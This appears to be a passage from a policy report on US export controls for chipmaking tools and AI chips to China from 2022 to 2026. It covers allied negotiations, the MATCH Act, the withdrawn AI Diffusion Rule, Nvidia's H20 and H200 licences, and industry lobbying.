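Servicing became the most persistent grievance. Chipmaking machines need constant adjustment, repair and software updates, and the manufacturer's engineers often do this work. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the three American companies cannot service tools in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, including tools they can no longer sell there. A supplier whose engineers work in a factory every week is also likely to hear first about the factory's next order.

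An American toolmaker in this position could ask Washington to lift the control or extend it to foreign competitors. Lifting it was unlikely, since both parties supported a hard line on Chinese chips. In January 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's main trade group, complained to the Commerce Department that foreign rivals could still sell to and support advanced Chinese factories, and asked for controls shared with allies. Some of the strongest advocates of denying China technology wanted this too. The office of Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, argued in a press release that exempting foreign toolmakers from the American rules undermines the controls' purpose.

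The American toolmakers wanted foreign competitors to share their losses, but they had not come to favor export controls. If Tokyo Electron must leave a factory that Applied Materials has already left, Applied loses nothing further, and Tokyo Electron can no longer take its customer. The American rocket makers of the 1990s had a different aim, which was to keep foreigners out of their market.

The control is also more effective if it binds the allies. If a Japanese machine replaces an American one, China loses little and the American company loses the sale. The American toolmakers therefore had a good security argument for binding the allies, as well as a commercial one, though only for machines that China could not soon make itself.

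### The Dutch and Japanese negotiations

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes the allies' difficulty as a coordination problem, in which restrictions work only if all suppliers act together but no country wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market. The Dutch government had withheld a licence for exporting EUV machines to China since 2019, after American pressure. The talks that followed the October 2022 rule were about older lithography machines and Japanese equipment.

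The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for its more advanced DUV machines in September. Neither country named China as the target. *Choking on Export Controls?* (Kilcrease, 2025) considers this a political success because the three countries agreed on joint controls in peacetime and outside the formal control regimes. It credits long diplomacy, detailed technical talks and a clear security argument. Cooperation over sanctions on Russia had also created goodwill.

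The Dutch and Japanese controls remained narrower than the American ones. For example, they did not prohibit Dutch and Japanese citizens from working in advanced Chinese factories. In October 2023, Washington dealt with one gap itself by claiming authority over two more ASML lithography models bound for advanced Chinese factories, because the machines contained American parts. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* notes that the United States asserted this authority until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls. The Hague took over licensing of the two models in September 2024, keeping formal control of Dutch exports by doing roughly what Washington wanted.

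Older machines still worried supporters of stricter controls. FDD Action (2026), a campaign group on that side, says that gaps in the allied rules let Chinese chipmakers import hundreds of older DUV machines. Engineers can use these to make advanced chips by multi-patterning, which means printing one layer in several passes to get finer lines than one pass allows. Each extra pass takes time and can introduce errors, so the method produces fewer good chips and costs more. It can still be worth using if the government is willing to pay.

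### The MATCH Act

In spring 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, the bill would give officials 60 days to list the key tools and factories, and give the Commerce Department 150 days to negotiate equivalent controls with allied supplier countries, mainly the Netherlands and Japan. If the talks failed, the United States would apply its own controls to those countries' companies.

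The Senate version of the MATCH Act would cut off the factories of five Chinese chipmakers (CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC) from foreign tools, servicing and technical support, according to the Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. In April, a House committee received a longer substitute text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

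1. Officials identify "chokepoint" equipment within 90 days. This is mainly equipment that China and other countries of concern cannot make in large numbers at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The definition is close to a foreign availability test, although the bill also names some equipment that must be on the list.
2. Diplomats ask the allies to control this equipment throughout China and to presume that applications should be refused. The allies must also require licences for servicing.
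3. After 240 days, officials either certify that the allies have done this or give Congress a list of those that have not. Commerce may extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days.
4. For a country on that list, Washington applies American controls to its companies' machines, or restricts the supply of American parts for them. For sales to the targeted factories, any amount of controlled American content is enough, rather than the usual 25%.
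5. If the ally later adopts matching rules, officials may drop the American ones. They must reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally has materially weakened its controls.

The act exempts existing factories in China that companies based elsewhere still own and operate, and it expires after five years. Two clauses seem to answer the American toolmakers' complaint directly. One bars the Commerce Secretary from using the extension in a way that harms American companies' technological lead over allied ones. Under the other, the act may not be read as requiring controls on American companies that their allied rivals do not face in practice.

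The threat to the allies is credible because American technology is hard to avoid in this industry. ASML's deep ultraviolet light sources, for example, come from its subsidiary in San Diego, and the House text lists such light sources among possible chokepoint equipment. But Reagan used the same method against the Siberian pipeline in 1982, and foreign manufacturers responded by designing products without American parts. Unlike Reagan's order, the MATCH Act at least gives allies time to act first.

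European governments still dislike the MATCH Act. According to the Taiwanese report by 葉, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected that allies should settle export controls through consultation rather than have one side impose them. The White House reportedly told the Europeans that the bill was Congress's own initiative. Stan (2026), in *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*, reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, flew to Washington on 9 December to lobby against the bill, after telling the Dutch parliament that it went "way too far". The day before his trip, Congress had put a version with the shorter deadline of 150 days into its drafts of the annual defence bill. This version also requires licences for servicing, exempts foreign-owned factories and expires after five years.

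ASML told Dutch members of parliament that the curbs could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk, nearly all of the company's Chinese business. JPMorgan expects the bill to reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by about 10%, or roughly half of China's current share of revenue. JPMorgan's lower estimate is more plausible if factories for older chips can still buy some machines.

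The fear of retaliation has some basis. In January 2026, in a separate dispute, China restricted exports of certain materials to Japan. CSIS reports that over the next two months, Chinese exports of the controlled products to Japan fell by 43%. Shipments of rare earths, which are metals used in many electronic products, fell by 78%. Japan's government therefore has to consider the risk of retaliation as well as Tokyo Electron's sales.

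### What the controls cost American companies

The best evidence on share prices comes from earlier controls on particular Chinese companies, not from the October 2022 rule alone. Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, studied American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. Over the 20 days after an announcement, these suppliers' shares did about 2.5% worse than the wider market's returns would have predicted, a loss of some $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. The suppliers' profitability, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

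Affected companies also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not under any control, and they did not replace them with more customers at home or in friendly countries. A control can therefore cost companies more than the sales it forbids. Share prices are an imperfect measure of that cost because they reflect investors' fears, which may have included Chinese retaliation or further controls that never came.

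Licensing delays also hurt exporters. In March 2026 CSIS surveyed semiconductor and information technology companies about the previous year. Some 56% reported average waits of more than 180 days for a licence decision, and 33% reported more than 300. Of the companies surveyed, 54% said they had lost business because of delays, and 42% had more than $10 million of exports waiting for a decision. CSIS also reports that 58% had lost customers to foreign competitors, but this figure probably refers to a smaller group, since only 54% of all the companies had lost any business. Companies that want faster licences have a reason to report large losses, though a six-month wait would frustrate any customer.

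The October 2022 controls did not visibly reduce research at Nvidia, the company they most targeted. Its research spending rose from $7.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later, while its revenue grew almost fivefold. Run Faster officials had feared that lost exports would leave companies too little money for research. During the AI boom, however, Nvidia had other customers for nearly everything it could make. It might have spent more on research if it could have sold freely to China, but lack of money was not holding that research back. The officials' argument is stronger for toolmakers, which earn a larger share of their revenue in China and have not grown nearly as fast.

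### Did the controls buy time?

China's lack of EUV machines is the clearest sign of delay. Engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype by early 2025, but it had not produced a working chip by the end of that year. Analysts do not expect China to reproduce even ASML's advanced DUV machines before about 2030. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a seven-nanometre processor made by SMIC, the country's largest chipmaker. This surprised people who had expected the controls to stop such production, but Taiwan's TSMC had been mass-producing seven-nanometre chips since 2018.

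China's output of AI chips has also been a weakness. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but he also warned against complacency because China was investing heavily to catch up. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had little reason to make American policy look effective, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips rather than money.

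This evidence does not show how much of the delay the October 2022 rule caused. The Dutch had blocked EUV sales three years earlier, and making advanced chips is difficult even with every machine available. The rule probably matters most for slowing the expansion of Chinese factories, which requires many more tools and regular servicing. FDD Action predicts that ending the servicing of DUV machines could make Huawei's existing equipment obsolete within a few years, but it is an advocacy group, and Chinese engineers would presumably learn to do some of the repairs.

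CSIS argues the opposite, that the controls sped up China's shift from American products to its own. China had wanted technological independence for years, but many Chinese companies preferred American products because they were better. Once they could no longer rely on American suppliers, they shared the government's interest in independence. For example, Washington lifted its 2025 ban on chip-design software within weeks, but Beijing had already moved money to Chinese software companies and still treated the effort as urgent after the ban ended.

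The United States also gave more companies a reason to look for other suppliers. According to CSIS, the United States added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year to its main trade blacklist, the Entity List, from 2014 to 2018. It added 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024, many of them for helping Russia evade export controls. A company not yet on the list may reasonably want a Chinese supplier in case the United States adds it later.

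But Chinese chipmakers bought $38 billion of Western chipmaking tools in 2024, which they would hardly have done if they could have replaced them quickly. They may have been stockpiling to give domestic toolmakers more time, so the purchases do not refute CSIS's claim about substitution, but they do show that good substitutes were not yet available for much of what the chipmakers needed.

The two cases are compatible, because a control can hold back Chinese chip production for several years and still leave China with a stronger chip industry afterwards. Whether the controls are worthwhile depends largely on how much the next few years matter. People who expect AI to transform military power before 2030 will value an early delay highly, while those who expect a slower contest will worry more about losing a market and creating a competitor.

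The exception that Leung and colleagues made in 2019 has held up fairly well. Chips and the machines that make them have been easier to control than algorithms, and a few countries still dominate their production. So far, the warnings about commercial damage have been more accurate for the toolmakers than for Nvidia. Leung and colleagues also argued that controls need allies willing to harmonise their rules, which proved the hardest condition to meet. The Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to part of this harmonisation, and by December 2026 Congress was trying to compel the rest.

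## The worldwide licensing rule for AI chips, January to May 2025

The October 2022 controls on AI chips applied mainly to China. On 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. The products and the companies selling them were much the same as before, but the rule covered far more customers, so it is a good test of whether breadth in itself provokes resistance. Four months later, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

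### Three groups of countries

The rule sorted countries into three groups, much as the 1995 computer rules had sorted them into tiers. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule's text in a database of AI policies, lists the favoured countries and the limits on the rest.

| Group | Countries | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan | Almost unlimited, once the buyer had signed a declaration |
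| Middle group | Most of the world, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, Mexico, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Officials would normally approve licences until the country reached its cap, then refuse them |
| Restricted | Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China | Officials would normally refuse licences |

The dispute was about the middle group. The restricted group, made up of arms-embargoed countries, changed little and caused little argument. Oracle, the American software and cloud company that attacked the rule most fiercely, complained that officials had gone beyond that list.

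### How many chips Poland could have bought

The caps used the same processing score as the earlier thresholds. From 2025 to 2027, each middle-group country could import chips with a combined score of 790 million. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so Poland could have bought about 50,000 of them over the three years, or about 25,000 of a chip with twice the score. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that weaker chips such as the H20 did not count towards the cap.

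There were several ways to get more chips into the country.

| Route | Limit (combined score) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Poland's cap for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The cap if Poland gave Washington security assurances | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One national trusted operator, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
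| One national trusted operator, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

A trusted operator was a company that BIS had approved to run data centres without applying for a licence for each shipment. A local company could seek national status if its government had an arrangement with Washington. The company also had to meet strict security standards, rule out uses that violated human rights and remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment.

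Companies based in the United States or the 18 allied countries could apply for universal status, which covered data centres in most of the world. Companies with this status could place up to 25% of their AI computing power outside the allied group, with no more than 7% in any one country, and American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American cloud company that owned a million H100s could have installed 70,000 in Poland, more than the cap allowed all ordinary Polish buyers combined, while a company with 200,000 could have installed only 14,000 there.

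In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025), an Oracle executive dismissed the exception for small orders as "almost meaningless". It allowed each buyer 1,700 H100s a year, which was certainly too few for a cloud provider but would have satisfied most universities and hospitals. By the second year, a single buyer could have bought more than the 2,048 chips on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model, so officials who feared smuggling might reasonably have worried that the exception was too generous.

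### Smuggling and offshoring

Chinese companies could get around the earlier controls by buying chips through third countries, a problem that CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* calls grey-market rerouting. They could also build data centres abroad through shell companies or rent computing power there. In 2023 the Biden administration responded by requiring licences for several more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

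The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes how this worked for G42, a large Emirati technology company. After months of negotiation, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and became a partner of Microsoft. In return, it got Nvidia chips. Officials liked the result but thought the process was too slow to repeat for every country. The caps and the trusted-operator scheme were meant to replace such negotiations with standard terms.

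The government also wanted to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. The White House said it was essential not to "offshore this critical technology", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden’s new AI restrictions as ‘misguided’*. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that advanced AI could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and help people without expertise to develop chemical or biological weapons.

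A national cap is better suited to limiting offshoring than to stopping smuggling. A smuggler can do damage with a few thousand chips, far below any country's cap, while offshoring becomes a concern only when someone gathers hundreds of thousands in one place. Glueck argued that data centres of that size use too much power to hide, and that officials should find out who runs them and regulate those alone. This was Oracle's best argument, although his proposal would have done nothing about smaller purchases that ended up in China.

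### The exporters' case

Nvidia had more to lose from a worldwide rule than from a control on China. Fortune (2025) reported that the company earned more abroad than in the United States, and that China accounted for only 17% of its revenue. Nvidia publicly called the rule a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret" and praised the policies of Trump's first term. It also complained that the rule would control technology already found in gaming computers. This complaint was misleading because an exception let companies send chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres to most of the world without individual licences.

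Oracle began campaigning against the rule before it came out. In December, Glueck (2024) compared the draft unfavourably with the Clipper chip, the Clinton administration's failed encryption plan, in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*. He argued that countries under a quota would buy from China instead and make up for weaker chips by using more of them. In January he added that the rule would shrink the world market for American chip firms by 80%. That figure makes sense only if American companies would have lost nearly every sale to the middle group, but the rule allowed many of those sales. His complaint about costs was more solid, because trusted operators had to meet a standard that Washington uses for its own most sensitive unclassified data and that thousands of commercial data centres had never needed to meet.

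The 7% limit would have hurt companies that planned to concentrate their foreign data centres in one country. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a guide for investors, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) put "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears" in the headline and warned of stranded capacity in Malaysia. But according to Fortune, Microsoft had also lobbied against the rule. It evidently did not think an advantage over smaller rivals made up for limits on its own expansion.

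The trade associations objected to the haste as well as the content. CCIA, which represents computer and communications companies, had joined four other groups in a letter of protest in December (CCIA, 2025). NFTC, a foreign trade association, complained in a published letter to Biden that officials had issued the rule without consulting industry or academics (NFTC, 2025). The head of the Semiconductor Industry Association accused the officials of "ceding strategic markets to our competitors" (Mobile World Live). In April the association asked the new administration to "rethink" the rule (Export Compliance Daily, *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

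All of them relied on foreign availability, but there was little evidence for it in early 2025. The Carnegie Endowment reported that Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its own advanced AI chips. China was still importing, stockpiling and smuggling Western chips for its own use. *America's AI chip rules keep changing*, published by Tom's Hardware, quotes a specialist, McGuire, as saying that the alternative to American AI chips was "no AI chips". The exporters had a better argument about the future, since a country that was refused chips in 2025 might be more inclined to buy from Huawei once Huawei had some to sell.

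### Allies in the middle group

Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the favoured group, and 19 of NATO's 32 members were outside it. The European Commission responded on the day the rule was published with the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, which called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The split was awkward for the Commission because the EU is a single market, and the rule would have given companies a reason to build data centres in Germany rather than Poland.

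Poland and Switzerland had particular reason to be annoyed. Both were on the list of favoured countries that Glueck published in December but had been dropped by January. PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute, warned in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* that the rule could harm Poland's digital strategy and cause tension inside the EU. The law firm Steptoe names Israel as another aggrieved ally. None of these countries made rival AI chips, so they were protecting their access as buyers, unlike the Dutch and Japanese governments in the toolmaking dispute.

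### Who supported the rule

The rule's supporters had few chip sales to lose. The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party strongly encouraged the administration to go ahead with it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, defended the approach in the *Wall Street Journal* with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term.

In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Anthropic asked the new administration to keep the rule and strengthen it. Anthropic trains AI models on these chips, so it stood to gain if Chinese competitors had fewer of them. The rule also controlled some AI models, but no existing model met its threshold. The companies' commercial interests don't refute Anthropic's security argument for the rule or Nvidia's argument against it.

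The Washington think tank CNAS (2025), which had no product to sell, was more selective. It wanted to keep something like a cap on chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, which it thought could overtake the United States in AI, while making small purchases easy for everyone. This would have kept the limit on offshoring and removed most of the dispute with allies.

### The withdrawal and what replaced it

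On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Officials said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to the law firm Steptoe. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, noted that BIS promised a replacement but gave no date or details.

Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, at the start of a tour of the Gulf. Later that week the United States and the Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the 50,000 chips allowed under a national cap would use about 70 megawatts. Even the 320,000 chips that a national trusted operator could have had by 2027 would use only about 450 megawatts, less than a tenth of the planned capacity. The United States was again negotiating with one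 government at a time, but over many more chips.

The administration also began to promote the exports that Biden's officials had tried to ration. Trump's July executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), called for the worldwide adoption of American AI technology. The Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program in October. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the program promotes "full-stack" packages, which combine chips with the other parts of an AI system. The Commerce Department (2026) invited companies to propose packages between April and June 2026. This policy was close to the Run Faster position of the 1990s and to Glueck's advice to "flood the zone".

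BIS did not formally rescind most of the rule until 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) shows that the document rescinding it also restored part of its reach. Citing the risk of diversion, officials added licence requirements for AI chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the new rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. The new rule exempts qualifying American-owned customers in the five countries if exporters report the shipments. American cloud companies therefore avoided the kind of limit they had fought in 2025, but it still applied to local buyers.

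### Resistance or a new president?

Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft had lobbied the Biden administration without success. They made much the same arguments to the Trump administration and won within four months, so the election must have mattered a great deal.

A wish to undo Biden's work does not fully explain why Trump's officials dropped the licensing rule, because they kept a second rule that BIS had issued in the same week of January 2025. That rule made chip factories check who had designed the advanced chips they were producing, and the new administration tightened it in November 2026. The rule they dropped was the one that limited sales to most of the world and had angered allies. It also had Republican defenders, including Pottinger, and the administration left it in place for nearly four months before deciding.

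The formal consultation probably had little influence on the decision to withdraw the rule. Companies of this size had more direct ways to reach officials. BIS (2025) recorded 67 comments on the rule, compared with 245 on its 2018 request about emerging technologies, and officials announced the withdrawal before the comment deadline.

The Gulf deals suggest another explanation. Trump may have wanted to offer chips on his tour, and the caps would have hindered that diplomacy regardless of Nvidia's views. Nvidia would have gained just as much if this was the reason.

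A later episode makes it somewhat easier to tell the two main explanations apart. Trump's own officials drafted a rule that would have reviewed chip exports in tiers based on computing power. According to Fudan University, the draft alarmed parts of American industry and was abandoned. A change of president cannot explain that, though officials may have had reasons other than industry's alarm.

Dated drafts and meeting records from early 2025 could settle whether the election or resistance to the rule better explains its withdrawal. If officials had decided to withdraw it before the companies reached them, the election explains most of the decision. If they were still revising the rule and gave up after meeting exporters or foreign governments, resistance explains most of it. On the present evidence, the election probably made withdrawal possible, and the breadth of the opposition helps to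 explain why officials withdrew this rule but kept the narrower one.

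## Nvidia's sales to China and the US defence bills, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, a month before it dropped the worldwide licensing rule, the Trump administration tightened the controls on China by requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20 to Chinese customers. Nvidia had designed that chip to fit just under the 2023 thresholds. The requirement did not affect buyers in allied countries, so the resistance came mainly from the companies selling the chips. By December Nvidia had permission to sell China a much more powerful chip. Congress then spent much of 2026 trying to limit the president's freedom to approve such sales.

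### From the H20 to the H200

People in the chip industry had expected limits on Nvidia's H20 chip. In early April Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, that cost $1 million a head. The White House then shelved the planned limits, according to Michigan Public's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia H20 chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025). Before the month ended, the Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence after all, and it turned down Nvidia's first application.

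Officials changed course again in the summer. In July, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences, according to S&P Global. In August, the bureau approved Nvidia's H20 and the MI308, from its rival AMD, in return for 15% of the proceeds. Trump and Huang reportedly negotiated some of the terms themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026).

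On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the sales. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same processor, so its processing score is also about 15,800. That is nearly seven times the H20's score and more than three times the limit of October 2022.

| Date | Decision | Government's share |
|---|---|---|
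| April 2025 | Officials require a licence for the H20 and refuse Nvidia's application | None |
| August 2025 | Officials approve the H20 and AMD's MI308 | 15% |
| November 2025 | Officials reportedly refuse the B30, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation | None |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump announces H200 sales | 25% |
| January 2026 | Officials start judging H200 applications case by case instead of presuming refusal | 25%, collected as a tariff |
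| May 2026 | Ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, reportedly have approval to buy H200s | 25% |

The 25% share depends on an indirect shipping route. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that officials still presume they will refuse shipments to China from outside the United States. The chips must therefore enter the United States, where an independent laboratory tests them before export. In January Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips unless they were for American use, so Nvidia pays it on chips that arrive only for testing.

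The tariff may also solve a legal problem. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law bars the bureau from charging for considering or issuing a licence. The 15% share of H20 sales looked open to legal challenge under both. A tariff on imports has a firmer legal basis, although a critic could object that these chips incur it only because they are about to be re-exported.

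Under this arrangement, both the government and the exporter earned money from each sale the government approved. Some former officials objected to trading national security decisions for revenue, and in November 2026 senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees began investigating the arrangement.

Nvidia's lobbying is only one possible explanation for the approvals, because the administration was also holding back export controls to get a trade deal with Beijing. In November 2025 it suspended a rule that would have extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. In exchange, China suspended new export controls that had threatened American manufacturers' supplies. Trump approved H200 sales to China a few weeks later.

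### Dependence or computing power

The case for selling resembles the Run Faster argument of the 1990s. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*, Nvidia warned in 2025 that restrictions could end American dominance of the AI market. Supporters of sales add that Chinese companies that use American chips come to rely on them. Much of this reliance comes from software. Engineers write AI programs for Nvidia's chips with the company's CUDA tools, so switching to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting much of that work. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) announced the H200 rule, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

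Opponents reply that Chinese developers have capable engineers but too little computing power, which American chips would supply. In 2024, DeepSeek's founder named the chip embargo as his main problem. Some experts expect China's shortage of computing power to last until at least 2030 and think the United States should preserve its advantage. They also doubt that China would stay dependent on American chips, since it could switch to its own once they were good enough.

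China's behaviour since 2025 supports the doubters. After Washington approved the H20, Chinese officials raised security concerns about it. Nvidia sold only $50 million of H20s in one quarter of 2025, compared with total sales to China and Hong Kong of $4.03 billion in a quarter two years earlier (Stocktwits' *Nvidia May Have Just Scored Big In DC*). China now decides which companies may import advanced chips, and how many. In November 2026 an estimated 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval. China's competition regulator also ruled that Nvidia had broken the terms of a 2020 merger approval, partly by offering Chinese customers products that it had degraded to comply with American rules.

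China's government can leave 600,000 chips in a warehouse, so it does not depend on American chips enough to give Washington much leverage. But Chinese companies want these chips more than their government does. In autumn 2026 Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent may have ordered up to 3 million of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 chips. Nvidia sells these for office workstations, but engineers could also use them for AI, and the American controls may not clearly cover them. Orders on that scale suggest that the companies would stay with Nvidia if Beijing let them.

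The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong also show why opponents fear the sales. Kessler estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. If an H200 did no more work than one of Huawei's chips, the H200s would equal three years of production at that rate. They are also 12 times the number of H100-class chips that the worldwide licensing rule would have let Poland import in three years. Huawei has probably expanded production since 2025, so the H200s would add proportionately less now, but still a large amount.

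One part of the controls bars Huawei from having its best chips made at TSMC, which also makes Nvidia's chips. Some experts think this has protected Nvidia from a serious competitor.

The two sides also disagree about who the customers are. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records showing that the bureau had approved sales of Nvidia's and AMD's chips to Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and Tencent, all of which the US government has linked to the Chinese military. Nvidia maintains that the Chinese military has not bought its chips, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Both claims could be true, because a company with military ties can still buy chips for its shopping site. Outsiders cannot easily check how the chips are used, a problem that hawks also raised in the 1990s.

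### The Gain AI Act

Congress first seriously tried to intervene with the Gain AI Act of 2025, which would have required chipmakers to offer their advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under an American arms embargo (Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025)). Its supporters summed it up as "serve American buyers first" (Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025)). The bill was politically shrewd because it turned an export restriction into a benefit for American companies that could not get enough chips.

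Nvidia answered that the act would restrict competition worldwide in any industry that used mainstream chips (Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia May Have Just Scored Big In DC* (2025)). *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China* describes an "unconventional lobbying blitz" in which the company presented the Republican proposal as left-wing paranoia spread by people it called "A.I. doomers". The same article estimated that Nvidia could sell China as much as $50 billion of AI chips over the next year.

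The bill affected companies that sold chips differently from those that bought them. AMD, like Nvidia, would have had to offer its chips to Americans first. American cloud companies and AI developers would have been served before Chinese customers, which gave them a commercial reason to welcome the bill. But they also depended on Nvidia for supplies and may not have wanted to anger it. What each company told Congress cannot be inferred from these interests alone.

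In early December 2025 Huang met Trump and, separately, Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*. The White House had reportedly urged Congress to oppose the bill. On 3 December Bloomberg Law reported that negotiators had left it out of the annual defence bill, and five days later Trump approved sales of the H200 to China.

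The January rule on the H200 addressed some of the concerns behind the bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers only chips that are commercially available in the United States. The licence terms also reportedly limit China to half of the H200s that Nvidia makes. But officials decide whether a sale meets these conditions, and an American company waiting for chips has no right to buy them first.

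### Anthropic leaves the old computer lobby

In 2026 supporters of tighter controls tried again with the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking tools. In July Republican leaders in the Senate agreed to add all three bills to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. On 3 September the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) led other trade groups in urging Congress to remove them.

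ITI had helped lead the computer makers' coalition, which used the defence bill of 2000 to loosen export rules. This time, supporters of controls were using the defence bill, and ITI was trying to stop them.

Curi (2026) reported on 8 September, in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*, that Anthropic supported all three bills and had resigned from ITI. An ITI spokesperson said that opposing the bills was the "broad consensus position" of its members, who include Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI. Google and OpenAI stayed in the association while it publicly fought the bills, though membership alone does not prove that every company agreed with the letter.

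OpenAI and Anthropic both need computing power and compete with Chinese AI developers, but only Anthropic broke with ITI, so the split was not simply between sellers and buyers of chips. American companies may have opposed the bills because they wanted to sell their own products abroad. ITI warned in its letter that the Chip Security Act would spread the belief that "U.S. products and services cannot be trusted". That would worry Google, which sells cloud computing around the world, even if it did not care about Nvidia's sales to China.

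Anthropic had the same commercial interest as in the dispute over the worldwide licensing rule, since the bills would leave its Chinese competitors with fewer chips. Chips that Nvidia could not sell to China might also become available to American buyers. But Heritage Action and American Compass, two conservative groups that sell neither chips nor AI models, also supported the bills.

The industry split differently over chipmaking tools. ITI opposed the MATCH Act as well as the other two bills, although American toolmakers wanted Washington to restrict their foreign rivals. A trade association with members in many industries can bring more companies into a lobbying campaign, but it may also oppose a bill that some exporters would like.

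### The lobbying campaign

Nvidia came late to Washington lobbying. In the first quarter of 2024 it paid two lobbying firms $80,000 each, Wccftech reported, and a year later it spent nearly $1 million in a quarter. In the third quarter of 2025 it spent $1.9 million, according to Legis1, which tracks lobbying.

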